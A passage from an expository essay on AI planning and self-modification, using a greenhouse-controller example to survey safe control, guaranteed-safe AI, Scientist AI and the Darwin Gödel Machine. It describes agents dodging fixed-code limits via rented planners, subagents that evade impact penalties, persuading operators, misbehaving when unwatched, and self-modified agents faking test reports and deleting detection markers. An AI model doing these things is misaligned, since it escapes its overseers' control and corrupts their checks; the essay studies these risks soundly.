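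The maze was an easy case. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) ran planners on three published world models and carried out each planner's current plan after every round of search. The cross-entropy method's success rate did not fall with more search in the maze. But in a task called Wall, where the agent has to get through a door into another room, its success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the model's predicted results kept improving. In seven of the thirteen combinations of model, task and planner, the final plan failed on between 14% and 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved.

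Tian and colleagues traced the failures on Wall to an error in the published training data. The recorded positions changed only half as much as the pictures showed, so the model underestimated how far each action would move the agent, and the planner chose actions that were too large. The model had passed the usual test of prediction error, and no one had noticed the problem.

### What the remedies achieve

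Tian and colleagues compared several remedies on Wall. The table gives the success rate when the agent carries out a single plan without replanning.

| Remedy | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 39% |
| Keep actions within the range of the training data | 52% |
| Stop the search early | 56% |
| Penalise plans on which five models disagree | 61% |
| Check the plan against its own prediction | 76% |
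| Correct the data and retrain the model | 82% |

They devised the check in the fifth row. A small network estimates the total movement needed to get from one predicted state to the next. If this differs from the total in the plan, the planner lowers the plan's score. The check helped most where the planner had lost the most problems. Where it had lost few, the check did not help significantly, and in one case success fell from 67% to 52%.

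An *ensemble*, as in the fourth row, is a set of models trained separately for the same job. Their disagreement is a measure of how uncertain their predictions are. Suppose five models of the greenhouse all predict a score of 6 for a familiar plan, but predict 9, 9, 8, 5 and 4 for an unfamiliar one, an average of 7. A *pessimistic* planner subtracts from each plan's average a penalty proportional to the disagreement, for instance to the difference between the highest and lowest prediction, which is 5 for the unfamiliar plan. If it subtracts a tenth of this difference, the unfamiliar plan still scores higher, 6.5 to 6, but if it subtracts half, the familiar plan does, 6 to 4.5.

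Pessimism works, but someone has to choose the size of the penalty. In the experiments of *MOPO* (2020), agents that learned from fixed records did significantly better with such penalties than without. According to *MOReL* (2020), too much pessimism makes it hard to find any good policy, while too little may lead to poor results in the real environment. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids a fixed penalty by producing a range of policies, from optimistic to cautious, but notes that the uncertainty estimates may be wrong outside the data. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) adds that disagreement within an ensemble, measured as variance, combines the models' ignorance with real randomness in the world, such as the weather, which no amount of data would remove.

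When models share a mistake, their predictions match, so the penalty for disagreement stays low despite the error. This may be why the ensemble did only moderately well on Wall, where the problem was in the data.

Better training is another option. The simulation lemma leaves little room for a better formula, so *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that progress has to come from what the model learns to do well. Agrawal and colleagues tried two training methods. They first retrained the model on what happened when the simulator carried out the planner's bad plans, but this made no difference in two of three tasks. They then trained it on examples altered slightly in the ways that most increased its error, and scores rose by 16 to 34 points across six simulated tasks.

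Planning again after each action often helps more than any of this. On Wall, an agent that stopped each search early and could make a second plan succeeded 88% of the time without Tian and colleagues' check and 89% with it. Replanning doesn't help if the first mistake is irreversible, such as one that kills the plants.

A builder could also shorten the planner's look-ahead, which gives errors less time to build up but can make distant targets harder to reach. Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, tested a planner that imagined five steps and chose the actions that brought a robot closest to a target. Even with perfect predictions from the simulator itself, its success rate was 92% for targets five steps away but 41% for targets twenty steps away. The learned model reached 40% at twenty steps, so its errors hardly mattered at that distance. The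 planner failed because its look-ahead was too short to show the benefit of a detour, such as moving the gripper into position before grasping. A predictor 81 times larger didn't extend the range. Using nearby intermediate targets from an expert's demonstration worked much better, but the expert had already done the long-range planning.

### A guarantee that doesn't depend on what the agent learns

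Control engineers have a way to prove that a learning agent will never break certain rules. *Provably Safe and Robust Learning-Based Model Predictive Control* (Aswani, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2011) gives the agent two models. The planner uses the first, which learns from data, to find actions that perform well. The second is a simple approximation with a stated limit on how wrong it can be. The planner may take an action only if it is safe under the second model for every error within that limit.

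In the greenhouse, suppose the temperature has to stay between 15 and 30 degrees. Each day the controller can warm or cool the air by up to 3 degrees, and the weather adds or removes up to 2. The simple model is

tomorrow's temperature = today's temperature + *u* + *w*,

where *u* is the controller's choice, between −3 and 3, and *w* is the weather's effect, between −2 and 2. The controller doesn't know *w* in advance. To be safe whatever the weather does, it has to choose *u* so that today's temperature plus *u* lies between 17 and 28.

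If the temperature is within the limits today, the controller can keep it there tomorrow. Cooling by 2 degrees is enough if today's temperature is 30, warming by 2 is enough if it is 15, and some permitted choice works for every temperature in between. The same argument applies on every later day.

The controller uses the learned model to choose among the permitted actions. Suppose it is 26 degrees and the learned model predicts a cold day, which would call for warming by 3. That would bring the sum to 29, which is over the limit, so the controller warms by only 2. If the prediction is wrong and the day is as warm as the simple model allows, the temperature reaches exactly 30, instead of the 31 it would have reached without the restriction.

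This proof does not depend on how the learned model works, so it would hold even if that model contained a planner with a different goal. Its guarantee is similar to the four-litre cap on the tap, but goes further because it covers the greenhouse as well as the command.

Many systems respond too slowly for a check one step ahead to keep them safe. By the time a heavy lorry is a metre from a wall, no permitted action will stop it in time. In *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control*, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018) therefore require a backup plan, which is a series of actions that leads to a set of safe states despite any disturbance within the limits. If a learned controller proposes an action that leaves no such plan, their program changes the action only as much as needed to leave one. The program always has a safe action, because it can take the next step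 of the previous backup plan if every new proposal fails. Once the system is in the safe set, a simple rule that engineers have already checked can keep it there.

The proof applies only if the temperature starts within the limits, the thermometer is accurate, and the heater and vents work. Above all, the weather's effect must never exceed 2 degrees. If a heatwave adds 5 degrees, the controller may break the rule even though its program and the mathematics are correct.

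The builder has to find a limit that is both true and small enough to be useful. If she allows for 3 degrees instead of 2, the controller can still meet its guarantee, but it has less room to follow the learned model. If she allows for 4, the guarantee becomes impossible, because the heater and vents can't always counteract weather that extreme. Data can help her estimate the limit, but only if future weather resembles the weather on record.

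### The loss of an X-15

A fixed rule for adapting can fail badly when conditions change. One of NASA's three X-15 rocket planes had a flight control system, the MH-96, that adjusted its own *gain*, which is how far it moved the tail surfaces in response to a given deviation. The gain had to vary because the surfaces have little effect in thin air and a large effect in dense air. The system raised the gain until it detected a small, rapid oscillation, then lowered it again, so it didn't need engineers to supply the air density.

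On 15 November 1967, this plane went out of control at 230,000 feet and nearly five times the speed of sound, according to NASA's *The X-15 3-65 Accident*. The accident killed the pilot, Major Michael J. Adams, and had several causes. An electrical disturbance had degraded the controls earlier in the flight, and investigators thought that Adams had misread a display and let the plane turn sideways. The plane went into a spin and came out in a steep dive. The gain needed to fall as the air got thicker, but the MH-96 went into a sustained pitching oscillation and kept the gain too high, and the plane broke up.

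In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky later reproduced the behaviour in a simulation with a detailed model of the MH-96. The system had followed the same rule as on the plane's earlier flights. That rule suited an ordinary return through the atmosphere, but nobody had proved that it would keep the plane stable after a spin at such a speed.

Dydek and colleagues also present an adaptive controller with a proof of correctness. The proof is progress because it gives the conditions under which the controller is safe, but engineers still have to find out whether a particular flight will meet them.

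### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend this kind of proof to much more capable systems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, argues that such systems should meet standards at least as strict as those for critical infrastructure. Above a certain level of risk, developers would have to show that their system is safe.

The approach has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, and other people can check the proof. The greenhouse argument is a small example. Its world model is the equation for tomorrow's temperature, its specification is the range from 15 to 30 degrees, and its proof is a few lines long.

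The world model here is separate from whatever the AI has learned. People can inspect it, and it can allow for uncertainty, as *w* does. If the real world lies within that uncertainty, the planner can't gain from the model's mistakes, because the proof covers all of them.

Critics doubt that anyone can write such a model for the risks that matter most. In 2024 Andrew Dickson argued that because proofs apply to symbols, they can at best guarantee something about a rough approximation of the physical world, over a short time. Engineers can state how far the temperature of a greenhouse may drift in a day, but nobody can state such limits for how a new molecule will affect every person who takes it, or how a million readers will respond to a message. A related problem is that "harm" in the specification has to refer to something in the world model, and may no longer refer to anything if the model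 changes.

A planner can also favour plans that exploit what its model omits, and a proof relative to that model won't rule them out. Suppose the verified model of the greenhouse leaves out humidity. The controller may keep the vents shut to save heat, and every such plan will pass the temperature check while mould spreads over the fruit.

These objections don't rule out narrower uses, such as controlling a power grid or checking software, where good models already exist. Dalrymple and colleagues describe the approach as a set of research directions that could plausibly produce guarantees. Dalrymple was already leading a programme on the approach at ARIA, a British government research funder, when the paper appeared.

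### Scientist AI

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose removing the planner. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a *Scientist AI*, which would build theories to explain data and answer questions with probabilities, but would have no goals and take no actions. It could help people with research, estimate whether another AI's proposed action is dangerous, and help build more capable systems safely. In 2025, Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop it.

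Even a system that only answers questions can affect the world. If it predicts that a grower's tomatoes will die, the grower might stop watering them, making the prediction come true. A system that learned from such results might come to favour self-fulfilling predictions. Bengio and colleagues suggest a training objective that doesn't depend on interactions with the real world. They also suggest restricting the system to counterfactual questions, such as what would happen to the tomatoes if nobody ever read the answer.

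Without a planner, nothing inside the system searches for the world model's mistakes, but someone outside it can. If the grower asks for the predicted harvest from each of 10,000 watering schedules and uses the one with the highest prediction, she is acting as the planner, and the optimizer's curse applies to her. A short program that asked the questions for her and opened the taps would turn the system into an agent. Critics of earlier proposals for question-answering AI made much the same objection and added that people have strong commercial reasons to build such an agent.

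The same weakness affects a Scientist AI that screens another system's plans. Suppose it wrongly approves one harmful plan in a thousand. It will almost certainly stop a single harmful plan, but if an agent can submit a thousand different ones, and the errors are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one gets through. An agent that can learn from its rejections might need far fewer attempts. The operator can limit the number of attempts, or switch the agent off after the first harmful plan, and these rules don't depend on how good the world model is.

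## Getting around fixed algorithms through tools and successors

If a grower asks a question-answering system about 10,000 watering schedules and uses the best one, the grower has added a planner to a system that had none. A controller with a weak planner could similarly use outside help without changing its own code.

### The calculator argument

Arbital's pocket calculator example shows why an agent might want outside help. People saw that a different way of doing arithmetic would serve their goals better than the one in their heads, so they used the materials around them to build a device that works that way. An agent's reason to do the same grows with the gap between how it thinks and how it would choose to think.

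Suppose the greenhouse controller can now order supplies online and has learned that some companies rent out planning software. Its own planner looks three days ahead, and it expects to score 100 over the season. Records from other greenhouses suggest that a rented planner, which looks three weeks ahead, would score 120. The rent would take 8 off the score. There is also a 10% chance that the service would misjudge this variety of tomato, which would reduce the 120 to 60. Renting is therefore worth

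0.9 × 120 + 0.1 × 60 − 8 = 106,

so the controller rents. It would do so as long as the chance of misjudgement was below 20%. If the outside planner would score only 105 when it worked, renting would be worth 92.5, and the controller would do its own planning.

Strictly speaking, this isn't self-modification. Bayes' rule, the planner and the utility function are unchanged, and locking the program wouldn't prevent it, because paying for a service is the same kind of action as ordering fertiliser. But the old planner's only important decision now is to follow the new one. The four-litre cap still holds if it is still the last line of the program, but the builder can infer little about the schedules the plants will now get from what she proved about how her planner compares schedules.

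The controller also has to describe its goal to the service. If the order form has fields for a crop and a target weight but not for water or electricity use, the service will ignore both. Part of the goal would then stop affecting the taps, even though the utility function hadn't changed.

The gap can also grow while the controller stays the same. As outside planners get better and cheaper, a controller that did its own planning in its first summer may rent an outside planner by its third.

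### Successors

An agent could also replace itself by writing a new program, starting it on another computer, giving it control of the taps and switching itself off. Or several agents could improve one another. Suppose three neighbouring greenhouses have controllers A, B and C, where A maintains B's program, B maintains C's, and C maintains A's. None of them changes its own program, but after a few rounds all three may be running code that no person has read.

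*Embedded Agency* treats tools, successors and self-improvement as versions of one problem, *robust delegation*. The initial agent starts with all the power, because it decides what to build or rely on. Afterwards, the more intelligent system has the advantage, and the initial agent needs that system not to use its intelligence against the initial agent's goals. The same problem arises when an agent relies on its future self, which will have learned much more.

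A commenter on the Arbital article doubts that this adds much to the danger, arguing that if an AI builds another AI that people can't control, they have already lost control of the first one. On this view, the distinction matters only if the new system could become powerful quickly enough to turn a local failure into a catastrophe. The objection is fair for an agent that is already working against its builders, but it applies less well to the greenhouse controller, which rents the planner to pursue exactly the goal its builder gave it.

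### Why the boundary is hard to draw

A builder could try to forbid tools and successors as well as self-modification, but she would have to specify which actions count as any of these. *Embedded Agency* contrasts Alexei, who plays a video game from outside it, with Emmy, who lives inside the environment she is trying to change. Emmy has no well-defined input and output channels, and she is made of the same kind of parts as her environment. For an agent like Emmy, opening a valve and overwriting a planner are both physical events, and either may affect the agent itself.

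The table shows five things the greenhouse controller might do to get a better harvest.

| Action | Does the controller's code change? | What chooses the tap settings afterwards? |
|---|---|---|
| Overwrite its own planner | yes | the new planner |
| Write a planner and run it on a spare computer | no | the program on the spare computer |
| Rent a planner | no | the outside service |
| Persuade the grower to install an upgrade | yes, but the grower changes it | the upgraded planner |
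| Ask the grower to clean the camera lens | no | the old planner, with better pictures |

Locking an agent's code prevents only direct self-modification. Tětek and colleagues point out that it may be impossible even to define self-modification without a clear line between agent and environment. They mention several indirect methods, including manipulating a human controller, influencing the development of a future AI, and exploiting bugs or the physical limits of the hardware. They add that an agent with only a limited ability to modify itself might achieve almost any modification given enough time. According to Everitt and colleagues, a humanoid robot could in principle use its arms and fingers to plug itself into a computer terminal and patch its own code.

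*Agents Over Cartesian World Models* divides an agent's work into observing, interpreting, deciding and acting, and describes ways to improve each. For the controller, these improvements could be a cleaner lens, more memory, a longer search or a second pump. People make similar improvements with glasses, memory exercises and artificial limbs. Only the longer search clearly changes the planner, but the cleaner lens might improve the harvest more. The essay argues that the boundary between agent and environment exists only in our descriptions, and warns that an agent that discovers this might start treating "become a different type of agent" as an available action.

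Some formal models drop the boundary between agent and environment. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau describe an agent modelled on AIXI whose code is part of the environment, and the environment can read and rewrite that code. In a later, more extreme model by the same researchers, the agent is just some of the bits in the computation that runs the universe. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, think this later model seems to capture every problem of being part of the world, but they doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence because it assumes so little.

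A builder has to choose between a narrow rule and a broad one. The narrow rule "Never overwrite your planner" allows four of the five actions in the table, while the broad rule "Never let an outside computation influence your choices" would stop the controller from reading the weather forecast. The builder could allow forecasts and forbid schedules from outside. However, a company could then sell forecasts of the harvest under each of 10,000 schedules, and the controller would only have to pick the schedule with the highest forecast.

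### The web page and the browser

Defenders of fixed algorithms can answer that the builder doesn't need to control how an agent thinks, as long as fixed code controls what it can do. They compare the agent to a web page, which can contain a program for any possible computation but can't replace the browser that displays it. A page can start other programs on the computer only if someone has given it a privilege it didn't need.

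Web pages already persuade people to install programs. A page that can't change a computer's security settings may still convince the user to change them. The defender could train the agent's operators to recognise such tricks. As a last resort, the operators could refuse to read anything the agent writes, which would protect them but defeat the purpose of an agent built to give advice. This would be much less of a problem for a greenhouse controller, which can water tomatoes without sending anyone a message.

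The analogy also assumes that builders will grant few privileges. Builders now routinely let language-model agents with frozen weights write and run code, because that is a large part of what people want from these agents.

### The anvil problem

An agent can also fail in the opposite way, by overlooking that its own hardware is part of the world. Wyeth and Hutter describe AIXI as believing that it acts on its environment from outside and that nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy. *Anvil Problem* quotes Yudkowsky's prediction that AIXI and its computable relative AIXItl will eventually "drop an anvil on their own heads just to see what happens".

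Suppose the greenhouse controller shares this belief, and there is a sprinkler above its computer that nobody has ever turned on. The sprinkler would also water a dry corner, adding 2 to a season otherwise worth 100. The planner predicts a score of 102 because it assumes that it will still choose the best settings every day afterwards. But the water destroys the computer on the first morning, the taps stay shut and the plants die. The controller makes the same mistake as an ignorant agent, which assumes that its current policy will make all its future choices.

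AIXI's hypotheses include environments in which some event ends all reward forever, so in principle it could learn to avoid the sprinkler. But teaching it this before it tries the experiment is hard. *The Problem with AIXI*, a dialogue between a defender of AIXI and a critic, discusses several ways to do it. The defender suggests that a person could press a button to reduce the agent's reward slightly whenever it approaches something dangerous, such as a cliff edge. The critic replies that some dangers give no warning, and that this method teaches the agent only what its trainers think is dangerous. The agent might also notice that it is punished only when somebody's hand is near the button, and go back to the cliff edge when nobody is there.

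The defender also proposes a scanner that reports the state of the agent's own transistors. The critic accepts that the agent would learn to predict the scanner's readings. But the agent would still evaluate each plan as if an intact copy of itself would carry out the rest of the plan, because that assumption is part of the equation that defines AIXI.

The critic may overstate the importance of the missing self-model. Any agent that learns by trial and error can make a fatal mistake before it has learned what is fatal. People who can't feel pain sometimes injure themselves severely, even though they know they have bodies.

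*Anvil Problem* mentions an argument that AIXI might avoid the anvil in practice if its designers redefined how it behaves after actions it wouldn't have chosen. Suppose engineers heat the controller's computer until it makes errors. The controller would have chosen three litres, but the faulty hardware orders one. Under the usual definition, the controller treats the one litre as an ordinary action and learns nothing about its hardware. Under the new definition, it recalculates what it would have chosen and compares that with the flow meter's reading. The simplest explanation for the difference is that heat interferes with the link between its choices and the taps. It could then infer that a soaking might break the link permanently.

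This depends on whether engineers can cause small, reversible faults first. It may also teach an agent more about damage than about upgrades, because a more intelligent version of itself is harder to predict.

Wyeth and Hutter study a more direct change, in which AIXI predicts its own actions and its observations as a single sequence. They prove that this can fail even in a trivial environment where each observation repeats the agent's last action. For some action sequences, the agent never becomes reliably confident that the observation will match its action. An adversary would have to choose these actions, though, and nobody knows whether the agent would choose them itself. If the agent also rescales its probabilities to add up to 1, it learns to predict any deterministic environment.

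Fixing the anvil problem may make the calculator problem worse. A controller that knows its choices depend on a particular computer can protect that computer, but it can also work out that a better computer would make better choices. Keeping the controller ignorant of this dependence wouldn't necessarily prevent the calculator problem. The critic in the dialogue argues that if AIXI built ordinary AIs to act for it, it would soon learn not to build ones that shared its blind spot.

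### Removing access

The simplest way to prevent the controller from renting a planner is to close its online account. This doesn't depend on the controller's preferences, and it is probably enough for a device that operates only taps and lamps, though the grower would have to order the fertiliser herself.

With more capable agents, the builder has to anticipate every way around the fixed algorithm. Tětek and colleagues cite Yampolskiy's argument that confining a powerful AI may be difficult or impractical. Everitt and colleagues expect highly intelligent agents to find ways to modify themselves whatever the builder does, so they consider it more robust to design agents that don't want to.

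### Penalising self-modification

A builder could instead have the utility function deduct points for self-modification. A deduction for overwriting code wouldn't discourage renting, so she might prefer to penalise any large increase in what the agent can do. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, review several such penalties. One of them, based on *attainable utility*, considers a list of goals that the agent isn't pursuing and asks how well it could achieve each of them. If *Q*ᵢ(*a*) is the best score it could get on goal *i* after action *a*, and *Q*ᵢ(∅) is the best it could get after doing nothing, the impact of the action is

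Σ|*Q*ᵢ(*a*) − *Q*ᵢ(∅)| / Σ|*Q*ᵢ(∅)|.

Suppose the other goals are growing cucumbers and saving water, and the controller could score 10 on each after doing nothing. If installing a better planner of its own would let it score 14 and 16, the installation has an impact of (4 + 6)/20 = 0.5. At 40 points per unit of impact, the penalty is 20 points, which outweighs a gain of 12.

But the controller could start an independent program on another computer. Suppose the controller can't give the program orders but could take back the taps at any time. The controller's own ability to grow cucumbers or save water hasn't changed, so the impact is 0, and the program can use the better planner to grow the tomatoes. Naiff and Goel report that a *subagent* of this kind can bypass penalties on increasing the agent's own abilities, but not penalties on reducing them. The controller might do just as well by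 persuading the grower to buy a better planner and run it herself.

Comparing an action with doing nothing is also a problem when doing nothing causes harm. Naiff and Goel point out that a self-driving car that does nothing in a bend will crash, and a controller that does nothing while a tap is running may flood the greenhouse. Penalties can also block useful changes. Tětek and colleagues say that the strength and stability of penalties on self-modification need further research.

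### Agents that don't want to change

A realistic agent won't damage its own goal, because it judges the future by its current utility function and foresees what a modification would do. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) identifies common learning methods that don't meet these conditions. Model-free learners learn which actions lead to reward without predicting the actions' consequences, so they don't evaluate future scenarios at all. Q-learning doesn't predict how a modification would change its later behaviour. The argument also fails if the reward function favours self-modification, as a learned reward function might.

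Even an agent that meets every condition would rent the planner, because renting scores 106 under its current utility function and not renting scores 100. This kind of unwillingness protects the goal but doesn't keep the algorithms fixed. The builder could make renting less attractive by giving the controller a planner so good that outside planners add little, but she would have to keep improving it as outside planners improve.

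### Corrigibility and monitoring

Arbital suggests that fixed algorithms may also need corrigibility. A corrigible controller would tell the grower before renting a planner, and if she objected, it would not rent one secretly or look for a loophole. Corrigibility would cover methods nobody had thought to forbid, a large advantage over locks and penalties.

But Tětek and colleagues describe corrigibility in powerful AI as far from solved, and *Embedded Agency* lists it as an open problem for successors too. Training the controller to seek the grower's approval wouldn't be enough. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* argues that an agent that maximises its total approval over a long period will avoid being shut down so that it can collect more approval later. The essay suggests that safe agents might have to care only about the short term, but tomatoes take months to ripen. The grower might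 also approve the rental because she wants more tomatoes. The controller would then be fully corrigible, but the greenhouse would still be run by a planner that the controller's builder had never examined.

Constant monitoring could catch many of the remaining cases, but only if the builder watches the right things. Checking the controller's code wouldn't reveal them, because the code is unchanged. Running a clean copy of the program on the season's records and comparing its choices with the controller's would detect tampering, but it wouldn't flag the rental as a fault, because the clean copy would rent the planner too.

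She would learn more by logging payments, network traffic and new programs, and by calculating what the original planner would have done without outside advice. If the original planner would have given the plants three litres and they got two, she would know that something else had determined the amount. She still might not know whether two litres was a mistake, because the only planner she understands can't look three weeks ahead.

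## What forgoing self-improvement costs

The grower understands her controller's planner, which looks three days ahead. If her neighbour's controller rewrites its planner every winter and now looks three weeks ahead, the neighbour will probably sell more tomatoes. According to Arbital, developers who restrict themselves to KANSI designs deliberately give up whatever capability self-improvement would add. Nobody knows whether a KANSI agent could be the first AI to reach a decisive level of capability, because that depends on how much self-modification adds and at what stage. Arbital gives this as one of several reasons why MIRI doesn't limit its research to such agents.

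### Is self-modification a separate problem?

In the discussion under the article, a critic argues that "self-modification" only means AI systems designing and building AI systems. Researchers already use powerful software tools for this work, and the critic expects the tools to improve, probably smoothly, until people have nothing left to contribute. Some tools will leave people with more understanding and control of the resulting systems than others. But if researchers can align this year's systems (get them to do what people intend), the critic sees no significant extra difficulty in letting those systems help design next year's.

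Arbital's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem* similarly argues that an AI that shares human values and has well-calibrated beliefs would already strike the right balance between reliability and efficiency when designing a successor. This is convincing for an AI that meets both conditions, but a controller can water tomatoes exactly as the grower wants and still have values too incomplete for designing other controllers. Tětek and colleagues' result also suggests caution, since a planner with a small flaw may approve a much worse planner.

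A defender of the category replies with Yudkowsky's position that making an AI safe is harder than making it powerful, so AI systems that invent new algorithms will help with capability while "helping out not at all" with alignment. One of the defender's examples is natural selection, which produced human intelligence but no way to control its goals. If AI systems invent unfamiliar algorithms, people's methods for inspecting and controlling the old ones may stop working.

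The critic suggests that AI might help less with alignment because researchers can test a new learning algorithm by running it, but may have no way to test a new alignment method except by asking a person. If an AI proposes a thousand changes to the greenhouse controller overnight, a simulator can score them all by morning, but an engineer who can check ten a day for hidden effects on the controller's goal will need a hundred days. The critic accepts that people could therefore be relatively good at alignment work, but not that AI would contribute nothing to it.

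The critic also concedes that faster progress means more generations of design, and that a failure in one can carry over into all later ones. If each new design has a 2% chance of such a failure, the chance of at least one is about 10% over five generations and 64% over fifty. Keeping the same design for longer would reduce this risk. The critic regards that as an ordinary trade of efficiency for safety, while the defender sees a difference in kind.

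The table shows what each of them has to assume.

| | Defender | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of progress | AI-made algorithms add little until AI reaches a decisive level | progress is fairly smooth, and developers who refuse AI help fall behind |
| Coordination | a developer with enough resources can stay ahead without an agreement | only a strong agreement, or a sudden world takeover, could keep everyone to slower methods |
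| Checking alignment work | AI systems contribute almost nothing to it | people may have to check the work, but AI can still do much of it |

The defender's assumptions are in some tension with Yudkowsky's other views. According to *Recursive self-improvement*, he predicts that a self-improving AI would probably bring a fast, abrupt and local jump in capability. If that jump is available early, a developer that forgoes it will lose to one that doesn't. The KANSI strategy works only if self-improvement stays weak long enough for a large organisation to reach the decisive level with known algorithms and vast computing power. The critic considers a general policy of using inefficient AI "clearly doomed" unless the world becomes convinced that the danger is extreme.

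### Eurisko

The defender's other example is Eurisko, a program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote in the early 1980s. *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* quotes Yudkowsky calling it perhaps the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built. Eurisko used rules of thumb, some of which could create or change others. It reportedly became champion at a wargame and produced good designs for integrated circuits.

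Lenat gave himself about 60% of the credit for the wargame victory, because he went through Eurisko's ideas and discarded the bad ones. Eurisko scored each rule for its part in valuable discoveries, and Lenat described one new rule that reached nearly the highest possible score by adding its own name to the credits of discoveries that other rules had made. He ended up keeping a small amount of code that the program couldn't modify.

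This fits the defender's claim that Eurisko improved itself somewhat but left every problem of control to Lenat. But it is weak evidence about how much self-modification can achieve, because Lenat didn't release the source code and for decades outsiders had only his descriptions. *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* reports that one of Lenat's papers left it unclear what the program's main loop looked like.

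### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a self-modifying program that tests its rewrites on programming problems instead of using the Gödel machine's proofs. It starts with one simple agent, a Python program built around a frozen language model. The agent has one tool for running commands and another for editing whole files.

The system keeps an archive of agents. In each round it picks one, favouring agents with high scores and few descendants. The chosen agent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The new version then attempts ten problems to show that it can still edit code. If it passes, it attempts about fifty more and joins the archive. On SWE-bench Verified, the most promising versions go on to 200 problems.

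After 80 rounds, the best agents could view a file by line numbers, replace a single piece of text, and make several attempts at a problem before asking a language model to choose the best attempt. The table gives the percentage of problems solved. Zhang and colleagues included Polyglot, a set of tasks in several programming languages, partly because language models had probably seen SWE-bench in training.

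| Test and frozen model | Original agent | Best rewritten agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0 | 50.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0 | 59.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified, o3-mini | 23.0 | 33.0 |
| Polyglot, o3-mini | 14.2 | 30.7 |

The system developed the SWE-bench agent using only Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the next two rows show that the improved code also helps other models. The agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, nearly as much as the agent developed on Polyglot. Developing the agent on Polyglot raised its SWE-bench score only from 20.0% to 24.5%.

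The best agent scored 38.0% on the fifty Polyglot problems that the system used for selection, but 30.7% on the full set, so the smaller set overstated the gain. This is probably another case of the optimizer's curse. Wang and colleagues note more generally that a learner can overfit when it selects its own modifications on limited evidence.

Zhang and colleagues ran two controls. In one, the original agent wrote every modification, so the agents it produced could get better at programming but never wrote modifications themselves. Scores rose at first, then levelled off. In the other, the system kept no archive and always modified its latest working version, so one bad change made later progress harder. The full system beat both controls on both tests.

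Of the systems in these experiments, the control with a fixed designer most closely resembles a developer who forgoes self-improvement, and it did worse than the full system. But the full system's gains came from a very simple starting point. Its final agent matched the best open-source, human-designed agent for SWE-bench but not the best commercial ones, and a single run took two weeks. Zhang and colleagues also note that newer models perform well on current tests with simpler surrounding code, so some of the system's discoveries may matter less now.

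In a separate experiment, the system learned to cheat. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote text that looked like a tool's output, including reports that all tests had passed, without running the tool. To detect this, the researchers had the program put markers around real tool use and checked whether the model imitated them. They scored each version from 0 to 2. One version scored 1.67 by catching and removing false reports. Another scored 2.0 after only two modifications by deleting the code that produced the markers, although its instructions said not to change them. The researchers hid the detection code from the agents because they cheated more often when they could see it.

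This supports the critic's point about checking, since the faulty version got the highest score and a person had to read the code to find out why. But people could read every modification, since each was written in Python, and the archive recorded which version it came from. The language model, the part of the system that people understand least, stayed frozen. Zhang and colleagues warn that repeated self-modification could eventually produce code too complex for people to follow, but in these experiments, whether people could understand the system had little to do with whether it modified itself.

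The system also couldn't modify the archive or the method for choosing which agent to rewrite. Later systems changed this part of the design. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which decides which agents to develop based on how well their descendants perform, and Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while working on a problem. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a system called Hyperagents lets agents edit the modification procedure itself, with gains in several domains.

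### New algorithms and more computing power

New algorithms still come from people as well as from self-rewriting agents. Estimating what a developer would lose by keeping to known algorithms requires separating progress due to better algorithms from progress due to more computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects the published estimates.

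*Algorithmic efficiency* here means the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of capability. If efficiency triples, a developer can train an equally capable model with a third of the computing power. The two gains multiply, so if computing power also grows 4.5-fold, the effect is the same as 13.5 times the computing power with the old algorithms.

The computing power used in training runs has grown by a factor of four to five each year since 2010. The table uses a factor of 4.5 and shows what different estimates of algorithmic progress would imply.

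| Estimated yearly gain in efficiency | Share of progress due to algorithms | Extra computing power needed to replace three years of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (initial training, small models) | 21% | 3.4 times |
| 2.5-fold (initial training, largest models) | 38% | 16 times |
| 3-fold (initial training) | 42% | 27 times |
| 10-fold (all stages of training) | 60% | 1,000 times |

The estimates differ partly because they cover different stages of training. They are also less certain for models released since 2024, because developers have published little about how much computing power they used.

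Epoch AI's December 2025 work on a "Rosetta Stone" for benchmarks puts results from many tests on one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Cunningham and colleagues use Epoch's data to estimate that the index rises about 6.5 points for each one-unit increase in the natural logarithm of computing power. A 4.5-fold yearly increase in computing power therefore adds about 10 points a year, and a threefold yearly gain in efficiency adds about 7.

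A developer that stopped adopting new algorithms would lose those 7 points a year, but it would also save money on experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into final training runs, with the rest going to experiments. If a developer could move all its research computing into the final run, the tenfold increase would add about 15 points, or roughly two years of algorithmic progress. But it could do this only once, and even familiar algorithms require some experiments.

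The calculation also assumes that an algorithm helps equally at every scale, and Cunningham and colleagues reject this assumption. Most of the gains so far have favoured large training runs. In an extreme version of their model, capability is

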